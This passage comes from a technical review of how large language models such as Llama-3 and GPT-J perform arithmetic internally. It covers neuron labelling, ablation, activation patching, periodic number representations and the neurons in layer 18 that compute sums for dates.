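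A neuron can also be labeled with a rule that is too broad. For example, a neuron might be active only when the first number is a multiple of 4. Its list would include half of the prompts with an even first number, and the rest of the list would be a random selection from the remaining prompts. The expected overlap with the rule "the first number is even" would be about 67%, enough for the neuron to get that label.

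### Which neurons contribute to 158

The prompt "226 − 68 =" fits some neurons' rules and not others. The table gives five examples from Llama3-8B.

| Neuron | Rule | Does the prompt fit? | Numerals it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0N8969 | The current number ends in 8 | Yes, at "68" | |
| L16N360 | The second number ends in 8 | Yes | 369, 271, 761 |
| L24N12439 | The result is from 150 to 180 | Yes | Numbers in that range |
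| L29N1647 | The result is a multiple of 8 | No, 158 leaves a remainder of 6 | 192, 384, 288 |
| L30N8806 | The two numbers are equal | No | 0, 000, 006 |

L0N8969, in the first layer, can mark 68 as a number that ends in 8. Head L15H13 copies information about the second number to the equals sign, where L16N360 responds to the same property. The numerals that L16N360 promotes have no obvious connection with 158, so its contribution probably depends on later layers. L24N12439 contributes more directly by raising the scores of 158 and its neighbours.

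Several neurons can together favour the correct answer even if none of them identifies it alone. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to numbers that end in 8, and a third adds 1 to numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Then 158 gains 3, while 157, 168 and 258 gain only 2 each. These three neurons alone would multiply the probability of 158 relative to each of those numbers by about 2.7, and hundreds of such neurons could make 158 clearly the most likely answer.

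A neuron's label depends on which rules are available. Nikankin and colleagues label L29N1647 "multiple of 8", but the ten numerals they list as its most promoted are all multiples of 16. They dropped divisors of 16 and above because no neuron met the threshold for them. The label may therefore fit the neuron's overall behaviour, but it doesn't quite describe what its value vector promotes.

### Disabling neurons by rule

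To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which the intact model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the matching prompts, and generally fell less on the others.

This is a better control than Rai and Yao's random neurons, because the same neurons are disabled in both cases and only the prompts differ. But it doesn't confirm the exact wording of a rule. Disabling any neuron will do more damage on prompts where it is more active, so a rule that picks out roughly the right prompts will pass. For example, disabling a neuron for multiples of 4 would harm prompts with even numbers more than prompts with odd ones, so the rule "even numbers" would also pass.

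The researchers give two reasons why the drop was only partial. Some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that fit their rule, and each prompt also fits several other rules, whose neurons continue to support the answer. They therefore ran a second experiment in which they disabled neurons from all the rules that fit a given prompt. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from rules that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, even early in training.

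Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The prompts it gets wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a lack of these neurons doesn't seem to cause the errors. But on those prompts, the neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer. A model gives a wrong answer when another number has a higher logit, so it would help to know how much the same neurons added to that number's logit.

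### Neurons that promote "eight"

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, started with attention heads to find individual neurons. They disabled each of the 1,024 heads in the original Llama-7B and measured accuracy on two-digit arithmetic. Disabling most heads had little effect, but disabling head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

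They then looked for neurons that depend on this head. They scored each neuron by how much it directly increases the log probability of the answer $w$ when added to the residual stream $x$:

$$I_j = \log p(w \mid x + m_j v_j) - \log p(w \mid x) .$$

They calculated this score with and without the head, and ranked neurons by the difference. For "3+5=", the top neuron was L28N3696. Without the head, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.13 and its activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95. Its top tokens include "8", "eight", "VIII", the French "huit" and the German "acht".

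A neuron scores highly only if it directly promotes the answer, so the answer will usually be among its top tokens. The ablation results are therefore more informative than the token list. For every one-digit addition and subtraction prompt, Yu and Ananiadou selected the top neurons for that prompt, then disabled either these neurons or all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31.

| Neurons selected | Drop in accuracy when disabled | Drop when all others are disabled |
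|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |

Within these layers, about 99 neurons are thus necessary and nearly sufficient. But they are selected using the answer and change from prompt to prompt, so they aren't a fixed set for one-digit arithmetic.

The important neurons also affect each other. The value vector of L19N5769, which promotes "eight", points in a direction that activates L28N3696. Across all prompts, disabling only the earliest of the 99 neurons lowered the activations of the important neurons by 15.8%. Some neurons in much earlier layers also contribute, but their top tokens are meaningless. L12N4072 promotes "rd" and "quarters" when its output is projected directly, but promotes number tokens such as "III" only after a later attention layer transforms that output.

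### Changing one digit of the answer

Disabling neurons can show that a model needs them, but many kinds of damage produce wrong answers. A stricter test is to predict which wrong answer the model will give. *Modular Arithmetic* looked for neurons that each handle one digit of the answer, and tried to change that digit without affecting the others.

They began with three-digit additions without carrying. For the units digit, they grouped the prompts by the two digits being added, so that 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both belong to the group "7 + 1". They then used the Fisher score to select neurons whose activations differ strongly between groups but little within them. They did the same for the tens and hundreds digits.

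To test the units neurons, the researchers replaced their activations on "347 + 231 =" (578) with those from "261 + 512 =" (773). If these neurons control only the units digit, the answer should become 573. Llama3-8B switched to the predicted number for 51% of prompt pairs. The rates were 33% for the tens neurons and 68.5% for the hundreds neurons. Llama3-70B had lower rates of 24% for units, 15% for tens and 33.5% for hundreds. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results at the best selection threshold for each digit.

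The groups also aren't sparse. In Llama3-8B, an average of about 60% of the neurons in a layer belong to one of them. The experiment shows that the model processes the digits separately to some extent, but it can't show what any one neuron contributes.

The units neurons don't seem to control the carry. When the researchers patched them in from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 requires a carry, the answer shifted mainly from 578 to 572. If these neurons also controlled the carry, it would have shifted to 582.

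This study finds much less overlap between operations than Nikankin and colleagues do. Addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons, depending on the digit. The Fisher score is high for neurons whose activation depends on particular digits, while patching identifies neurons that influence the answer. A neuron could respond differently to the digits in addition and subtraction but influence the answer in both.

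Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, achieved similar control with far fewer neurons. They used patching to select the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B with the largest average effect on addition. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it unchanged. This is compatible with the 3,200 neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' circuit, since a model may need many more neurons to do a task than have to be zeroed to make it fail.

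They trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the answer from the 320 activations, and it was right more than 90% of the time. They used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit value. To change a final 6 into a 7, for example, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero, then set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

This changed the units digit as intended in 81.4% of cases and the tens digit in 68.1%. For the hundreds digit, the rate was only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. The success rate for the units digit was lower in other models, at about 49% in Llama3.2-3B and 42% in Llama3-70B. Du and colleagues also used the method to correct 213 of 388 errors in the units digit, though this requires knowing the right digit in advance.

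General damage could not produce the chosen digit so often, so this is good evidence that these neurons together carry the digits of the answer. The results don't show that any single neuron stands for 7, because the intervention changes up to 100 neurons at once.

The single-neuron labels also transfer poorly. When Du and colleagues applied the 60% overlap test with rules for the digits of the result, only 66 of the 320 neurons, about 20%, received a label. Nikankin and colleagues' 91% involved many more types of rule, so the two figures are compatible. The share of "explained" neurons therefore depends heavily on which rules the researchers test.

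### Rules or periodic features

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the rule types, and that the model may use different categories. Ranges, remainders and digit patterns are natural categories for someone who learned arithmetic at school. If the neurons respond to something else, these rules could still overlap with it enough to pass a 60% test.

The main alternative is that models represent numbers as combinations of waves. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as divided between this "algorithmic" view and the heuristic one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the most detailed case for waves, based mainly on GPT-J and sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They model the residual stream at a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times a short list of functions:

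$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100 .$$

Each period $T$ places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and the term $a$ adds a straight line. Together they form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles. For example, 27 is at 252° and 58 is at 288° on the circle with period 10. The sum is 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position for a final 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 208.8°, which add up to 306°, the position of 85. Because 84 and 85 are 3.6° apart on this circle but 36° apart on the one with period 10, combining the circles makes the answer more reliable.

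To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's vector for a number with a helix approximation. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. So the helix captures most of what the model needs for addition.

GPT-J solved 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of its neurons were fixed at their average activations. The researchers approximated the input to each of the remaining neurons as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, plus linear terms, using 27 adjustable parameters per neuron. The model kept about 75% of its performance when these approximations replaced the real inputs.

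The wave account also fits GPT-J's errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high, as expected if the model gets the position on the small circle right but the position on the larger one wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether a failure to carry could explain the errors, but sums that require carrying were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a different pattern in work on ten-digit addition, where a wrong digit is usually off by one because noise disturbs the carry.

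The account is incomplete because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the two helices into one for the sum. Their evidence was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they attribute to its gated feedforward layers. They point out that they had seen no neurons in GPT-J like some that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B. The helix also did worse than a generic approximation of similar size on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

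Newer results suggest that Llama uses periodic features too. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on additions in Llama-3.1-8B to detect waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Changing these features in layer 18 changed the answer in the predicted way, and their 28 addition neurons fall into clusters that each write to one period. However, the researchers had to make the altered features ten times their usual strength, so the model probably also relies on other information.

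The steering results from Du and colleagues support the same conclusion. Changing a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it into a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Changing a 9 into a 0 worked 99.4% of the time. These rates make sense if the digits lie on a circle, where 9 and 0 are neighbours and 0 and 4 are nearly opposite. The size of the numbers could also matter, since 139 is next to 140.

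The two accounts overlap. A rule such as "ends in 8" or "leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5" is periodic. One of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe, L31N2919, promotes 63, 163, 164, 263, 363, 364, 464, 663 and 963. They label it by its digit pattern, but a wave with a period of 100 describes it just as well. *Modular Arithmetic* offers another way to combine the accounts, in which such neurons are parts of the groups for each digit position. For example, L19N136 responds to even results and belongs to the units group, while L23N2705 responds to results from 900 to 999 and belongs to the hundreds group.

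The accounts make different predictions about range neurons. If L24N12439 follows a wave with a period of 100, it should also be active for results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If it follows a range rule, it should be active in only one range. Sums of two numbers below 100 stop at 198, too low to show much of this repetition, so the test needs larger numbers.

For addition, periodic features seem the better description of how models represent numbers, because a few periods replace hundreds of separate rules. They don't yet explain how the neurons compute the sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models with similar periodic representations can still differ in their functional organisation, so finding these features doesn't show how a model uses them.

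### "Results near 160" and "subtraction"

None of these searches found a neuron that represents only subtraction. L24N12439 helps the model subtract, but its label describes the result. Four prompts would be enough to tell whether a neuron responds to results near 160, to subtraction, or only to both together. A tick means the neuron should be active.

| Prompt | Subtraction | Result from 150 to 180 | Both required |
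|---|---|---|---|
| 226 − 68 = | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 50 − 13 = | ✓ | | |
| 90 + 68 = | | ✓ | |
| 14 + 23 = | | | |

Nikankin and colleagues describe L24N12439 by its activations on subtraction prompts, which correspond to the first two rows. These rule out a general subtraction neuron. The third row would show whether the neuron also responds when an addition has the same result. (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) asks a related question about sums written in words or code.)

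The two kinds of neuron would also need different value vectors. A neuron for results near 160 can directly promote the numerals from 150 to 180. A subtraction neuron can't promote the answer directly, because the answer to a subtraction can be any number. It would have to cause later neurons to subtract, and this effect might not show in its top tokens. A neuron that promotes "minus", like L19N7900 in Rai and Yao's list, makes the model more likely to write the word or the sign, which doesn't help it complete "226 − 68 =".

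Overall accuracy on subtraction would be a poor test for L24N12439, because only about 9% of subtractions with numbers up to 300 have a result in its range. Even if the model got all of these wrong without the neuron, overall accuracy would fall by only about 9 points. Someone looking for a single subtraction neuron might then dismiss it, even though the model would need it for thousands of calculations like 226 − 68.

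## Whether the same neurons add in equations, word problems, code and dates

Most of the evidence about neurons like L24N12439 comes from bare equations such as "226 − 68 =". But a word problem about shopping, a line of Python and a question about dates can all require the same calculation. If a neuron contributes to a sum only when the prompt contains a plus sign and an equals sign, "addition" is too broad a name for it, because its role is specific to that notation.

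Reuse across formats doesn't by itself show that a neuron performs addition. A neuron that helps the model write the numeral 85 is useful in both word problems and equations, but also when the model subtracts 15 from 100 or copies a house number. It therefore matters whether the formats share neurons for reading the numbers, adding them or writing the result.

### The same sum in three formats

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, Python code and short word problems. Accuracy varied greatly by format. Of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B solved 2,442 in code, 1,899 as equations and 1,645 as word problems. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved 1,846 in code and only 528 as equations. Either the models use different neurons in each format, or they use the same neurons but the activations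 go wrong in the harder formats.

The researchers looked for the important neurons separately in each format and for each operation, using 100 prompts that the model answers correctly. They examined only the last token of the prompt and, in Llama-3-8B, only the layers from 16 onwards. These layers have 229,376 neurons, so patching each one on 100 prompts would take about 23 million runs. To save time, they first estimated the effect of patching neuron $j$ as

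$$E_j \approx (m_j' - m_j)\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt, $m_j'$ is its activation on a different prompt, and $E$ is the patching score that Nikankin and colleagues used. The derivative measures how quickly the score changes when the activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron at once. The estimate is exact only if the score changes in a straight line, so the researchers used it to choose 2,000 neurons per layer, patched those one by one, and kept the 200 with the largest average effect.

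In the first stage, they ranked neurons by the mean of the estimated effect plus its standard deviation, intending to favour large and consistent effects. But adding the standard deviation favours inconsistent effects. A neuron with an effect of 1 on every prompt scores 1, while one with an effect of 0 on half the prompts and 1.6 on the other half scores 1.6. This probably did little harm, because the shortlist was long and the final ranking used only the mean.

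Naganna and colleagues found that the three formats shared the largest proportion of neurons among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. The proportion fell with larger sets, so the formats share their most important neurons and differ more in the minor ones. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the shared set that the researchers analysed further has 784 neurons, an average of 49 per layer. Three random sets of 200 neurons from one layer would have about 0.04 neurons in common on average.

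Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, however, because any neuron that matters whenever the model is about to write a numeral will appear in all three lists. A fourth set of prompts could identify these neurons by requiring a number but no calculation, such as a house number mentioned two sentences earlier. Removing the neurons that matter for those prompts would leave a shorter list of neurons that are more likely to be specific to arithmetic.

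Naganna and colleagues then tested whether the shared neurons are sufficient and necessary. In the sufficiency test, they fixed all other neurons in the late layers at their average activations. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's when they took the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 in each layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. In the necessity test, they fixed only the shared neurons at their averages, and faithfulness fell quickly. Fixing an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers worked normally in both tests, so the model could still process each format differently before the shared neurons received any input.

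### Repairing a wrong answer

Naganna and colleagues also tested calculations that a model gets right in one format and wrong in another. For example, a model might solve 47 × 16 in Python but not as an equation. In that case, they recorded the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the Python prompt, then reran the equation with those activations in place of the original ones.

Replacing the activations of neurons from the top 50 or so in each layer repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. It repaired about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less regular when the activations came from code. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

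Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit and that failures come from the state of its activations. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. The successful run has already produced most or all of the right answer by the time its late neurons are active. A linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream more than half of the time from layer 19 onwards, in all three formats. The transplant may therefore just copy the finished answer into the failing run. That would still be evidence of reuse, since the rest of the network must be able to use the same activations after either kind of prompt. But the reuse would be in writing the result, and the original failure could have happened much earlier, for example when an attention head copied the wrong number.

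The labels support the same conclusion. When the researchers labeled the shared addition neurons using Nikankin and colleagues' rules, nearly four fifths of the labels for equations were about the result, and only about a fifth were about the numbers being added.

A control with mismatched operands would help show what the transplanted activations contain. Suppose the model fails on "47 + 38 =", and the activations come from a successful run on "21 + 16 =". If the shared neurons carry a particular result, the model should answer 37. If they only put the model in a state where it does arithmetic properly, it should answer 85, because the prompt still contains 47 and 38. A transplant with matched operands can't distinguish these possibilities, since both predict 85. Naganna and colleagues describe the mismatched control as part of their method but report results only for matched activations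 and random neurons.

### Labels that change with the format

A neuron that does the same job in every format should get the same label in each. Naganna and colleagues grouped the labels into families, such as "result in a range" or "result with a certain remainder", and checked how often a neuron had exactly the same families in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, this happened only 30.6% of the time on average.

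| Operation | Same families in all three formats | Expected from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is far above chance, but most of the shared neurons don't keep an identical description. The rates were even lower in Llama-3.2-1B, from 6.0% for division to 36.0% for addition.

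The labelling may cause part of the disagreement. A neuron can belong to several families, and one extra family in one format means its labels no longer match. The labels also depend on a 60% cut-off, so a neuron that follows a rule on 61% of the relevant prompts in code and 59% in word problems gets the label only in code, though its behaviour is nearly the same in both.

A looser measure divides the number of families two formats share by the total number found in either. It averaged 0.70 for addition, compared with 0.32 for shuffled labels. For multiplication it averaged 0.76, but shuffled labels reached 0.57 because many neurons have the same few common families. The families are also broad enough that a neuron responding to multiples of 3 in equations and multiples of 7 in code would count as a match, since both are rules about remainders.

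A more informative test would be to record a neuron's activation on every pair of numbers in each format and correlate the activations across formats, which requires neither families nor a cut-off. The evidence so far supports the claim that the same neurons contribute in the three formats, but only partly supports the claim that each one contributes in the same way.

### Six months after August

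In equations, word problems and code, the sum is also the answer, so it is hard to distinguish neurons that add from neurons that write the result. Questions about dates separate the two. To find the month six months after August, one can number August as 8, add 6 to get 14, subtract 12 and convert 2 into February. The sum, 14, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model represents months in a circle at the position where the month is named, but its mistakes suggest that it doesn't find the answer by moving around that circle. If it did, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. On questions with offsets of up to 24 months, the model was right every time the month's number plus the offset came to 12 or less, as in "three months after June", but only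 55.0% of the time when the total was larger.

To see what the model computes instead, the researchers looked for the part of the residual stream that carries each quantity. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small set of directions by trying out interventions. For a chosen layer, let $h_o$ be the stream at the last token of one prompt and $h_c$ the stream at the last token of another. The method replaces the first with

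$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o),$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The part of the vector that lies along these directions now comes from the second prompt, and the rest stays as it was. If the stream had two coordinates, with $h_o = (3, 5)$ and $h_c = (7, 1)$, and $R$ contained only the first direction, the result would be $(7, 5)$.

Training adjusts $R$, while the model's own weights stay fixed, until the swap changes the answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. Take "one month after July" as the first prompt and "three months after January" as the second:

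| Quantity that $R$ should carry | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Starting month | February |
| Number of months | October |
| Result | April |

The researchers trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested on 512 others, using at most 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 93% success. Just after it, success for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the result now worked for 85% of month questions and 94% to 98% of prompts in the other tasks, including plain addition. The feedforward part of layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two quantities into one.

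The next experiment shows that this quantity is the sum itself, before the model converts it to a month. Feucht and colleagues inserted the result from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if counting continues past December. Accuracy was at least 40% for each kind of date question, and for months it was close to the model's normal accuracy. In the other direction, they inserted the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, and the model answered 14, or occasionally 114. Swaps from month questions gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time and never made the name of a month more likely.

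Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when inserted into an addition, so at this point the model represents the sum before converting it to a month. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", inserting the intermediate result into an addition still gave the right total (here 30) in 63% of cases, so the errors in those cases happened after the addition.

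This is better evidence for shared addition than the repaired equations, because the transplanted quantity isn't the answer to the question it came from. The weekday results are harder to explain, because the researchers had to treat Monday as 5 to predict the results of the swaps, but in another experiment they got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

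### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

The swaps involve directions in the residual stream, and many neurons could write to those. To find the ones responsible, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's value vector lies in the subspace for the result:

$$\omega_j = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_j \rVert}{\lVert v_j \rVert} .$$

The score is 1 if the value vector lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The subspace for addition has 16 of 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. Only a few neurons in layer 18 score highly, and 28 exceed 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. At a score of 0.4, only 16% of the vector's squared length lies in the subspace, and the rest of the vector may do something else.

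They repeated this with the subspaces they had learned separately for the other tasks. This gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the hours neurons were among the 28 for addition. Shilov and colleagues instead rank neurons by gradients, and their method recovers 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the researchers set the 28 neurons to zero, and when they set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero instead. The date questions stay within one cycle, such as 12 months.

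| Task | Intact model | The 28 at zero | All others in layer 18 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |

The last column also serves as a control. Removing the other 14,308 neurons in this layer lowers addition accuracy by 8 points, so removing 28 random ones would be very unlikely to lower it by 70. But the 28 neurons are sufficient only within their own layer, because the other 31 layers keep working. They aren't strictly necessary either, as the model still solves nearly a quarter of the additions without them.

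Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on six other wordings of the date questions, including ones about deadlines, flights and birthdays. The model lost between about 30% and 48% of its correct answers. The effect was smallest for a question about when a pregnant woman will give birth, which the intact model got right only 18.8% of the time.

These 28 neurons write to directions that determine which number the model treats as the total, and they were selected without a list of words. Rai and Yao's search kept neurons that promote "plus" or "sum". The two methods could select the same neurons only if the words for an operation and its results occupied similar directions, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

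### Working out 18 + 4 on several circles

Each of the 28 neurons writes to the circle for one period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100), and its activation repeats with the same period as the sum increases. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company behind the study, explains that the model can then solve a small problem with remainders on each circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the remainders are:

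| Period | 18 | 4 | Total | Position on the circle | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 72° |

These three circles are consistent with 22, but also with 2, 12, 32 and every other number that ends in 2. The circle with period 20 rules out 12 and 32 but leaves 2, 22, 42 and so on, so in a question about hours, both 02:00 and 22:00 are still possible. A circle with period 50 or 100 would distinguish the two, but the neurons for those periods are nearly inactive on this prompt.

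The model must get the missing information elsewhere, possibly from neurons that fall below the threshold of 0.4. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because most of the additional errors that occur when only the 28 neurons are active in layer 18 involve two large numbers.

Period 2 separates neighbours such as 22 and 23 most sharply, by placing them on opposite sides of the circle, although a number's last digit already shows whether it is even. Two neurons, L18N10297 and L18N1712, handle this period. When the researchers set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as from an even month number to the odd ones beside it.

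The two parity neurons also show why the sign of an activation matters. Their value vectors point in almost the same direction within the subspace for the result (cosine similarity 0.997), but L18N1712 always has a negative activation, so it pushes the residual stream the opposite way. Comparing only the value vectors would miss this difference. L18N10297 is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and L18N1712 when two even numbers give an even one. L18N1712 is the addition neuron that Rai and Yao's first step could not have selected.

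Reversing the signs of all 28 activations lowers addition accuracy to 3.0%, while setting them to zero lowers it to 24.1%. This makes sense if the neurons write to circles, because reversing a vector turns it by 180°. An even sum then looks odd, and on the circle with period 10, a sum that ends in 4 looks like one that ends in 9.

Steering along these circles also changes the answers to date questions, although Feucht and colleagues trained the circles' probes only on additions. For instance, moving "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the probability moved to the intended month, but results varied between prompts, and the intervention largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the explanation incomplete because the circles had to be enlarged so much.

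In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gave the same model extra training on the months questions. The circles at layer 18 became cleaner for the periods that suit base 10, but not for other periods. If the model could easily have used a circle of twelve months for the calculation, one would likely have appeared during this training.

### How a gated neuron combines two numbers

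Adding positions on a circle requires multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who could not find this step in GPT-J, suggested that the model might use the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two numbers. Each term is a product of something about the first number and something about the second. A gated neuron can form such a product directly, because its activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_j)(x \cdot u_j)$. If the gate vector reads one number and the up vector reads the other, the layer multiplies the two readings.

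On the circle with period 5, 18 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The product of their cosines is −0.25 and the product of their sines is 0.56, so the identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the position of 22. In an idealised layer, one neuron would contribute −0.25 and another −0.56 in the same direction, and two more would contribute the two terms of the sine. Real neurons can't do this exactly, because Swish removes most of the gate's negative values.

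L18N8887 comes close to this division in the questions about hours. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and its up vector responds when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11. The activation is the product of these two factors, so it is near zero when either factor is, and large for "six hours after 15:00", where both conditions hold. The total in that example, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

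Feucht and colleagues call such neurons split, and count 17 of the 28 as split in the hours task. Their rule requires the gate and up vectors to each read one quantity at least 50% more strongly than the other. It doesn't require the two vectors to read different quantities, so the true number could be lower. The other neurons, including L18N8409, which has period 10, respond to both quantities through both vectors.

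In plain additions such as "18 + 4 =", none of the 28 is split. In these additions, the two numbers are already harder to separate before layer 18, and swapping either one succeeds only 62% to 64% of the time. The description of one vector per number therefore fits how the model handles some dates, but how it combines the numbers in an ordinary equation remains partly unexplained.

### Whether any one of the 28 encodes addition

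No single neuron in the group produces a sum. Six of the neurons have period 5, and only the sum of their outputs points to the right place on the period-5 circle. Suppose two neurons have value vectors that point to 0° and 90°. To represent 22, which is at 144°, the first needs an activation of −0.81 and the second 0.59. The first neuron would need the same activation to represent 23, which is at 216°, because the two angles have the same cosine.

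Such a neuron can fairly be described as contributing to the total's remainder after division by 5. The descriptions of the parity neurons are narrower still. L18N1712 is active only when both numbers are even, so it isn't active for 7 + 9, although the total, 16, is even. "Addition" describes only the whole group of 28 neurons, combined with the earlier layers that deliver the two numbers and the later layers that turn the total into a word or numeral.

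Even for the group, the name "addition" may be too narrow. All four tasks are additions, and Feucht and colleagues did not test backward questions such as "what month is four months before July?" If the same neurons represent 7 − 4 = 3 for that question, they combine numbers in a more general way and could equally be called "subtraction" neurons. If they are inactive on such questions, or zeroing them leaves the answers intact, the case for "addition" is much stronger.

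The number of neurons that tasks share also depends on how researchers select the neurons. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) learned a separate set of neurons for each task involving a cyclic concept, all in one layer, and these sets had few neurons in common. This result and the near-complete overlap among the 28 can both be right, despite appearing to conflict. If several neurons can do the same job, a search for a set that works may pick one of them for months and another for weekdays, while scoring value vectors picks all of them every time. Running the search twice on the same task would show how much the sets vary because of the search alone.

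### Other models and longer numbers

Naganna and colleagues tested only three models, all from the Llama-3 family, and the 28 neurons belong to Llama-3.1-8B alone. To replicate the result in another model, researchers would have to find that model's own group of neurons and show that it also works across formats.

The number representation that these neurons produce is more widespread. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which split numbers into tokens differently. Moving a digit halfway round its circle, which adds 5, often changed the number accordingly. The GPT-J neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled with waves have similar periods.

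Both neuron studies also depend on Llama 3's single-token numbers, because they intervene at the one position where the model produces the whole answer. Gemma-2-9B has a token for each digit, so it needs additional steps to combine a number's digits, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out. *Modular Arithmetic* describes digit groups in models with either kind of token, so some specialisation by digit does not depend on how numbers are tokenised.

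Tokenization also affects what a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, small models trained only on addition reliably developed circles when the numbers were several tokens long, because producing each token of the answer required a sum modulo 1,000. With single-token numbers, whether circles appeared depended on the training algorithm and on chance. For a model trained on ordinary text, learning that 8, 18 and 28 have something in common is useful in many other ways, but another model with single-token numbers might still add with neurons that have no periods.

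## Finding groups of neurons without a list of concepts

Rai and Yao searched for seven concepts, Nikankin and colleagues tried five types of rule about numbers, and Feucht and colleagues started from four tasks that all involve addition. Researchers who start from a list can find only what is on it. Rai and Yao could not have found percentage neurons, for example, because they had no category for percentages. A list also fixes the boundaries between concepts in advance. If the same neurons multiply and divide, a search with separate entries for the two operations will either split those neurons into two groups or label them all with one operation.

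Shilov and colleagues formed and tested groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B before asking what each group does.

### How the groups form

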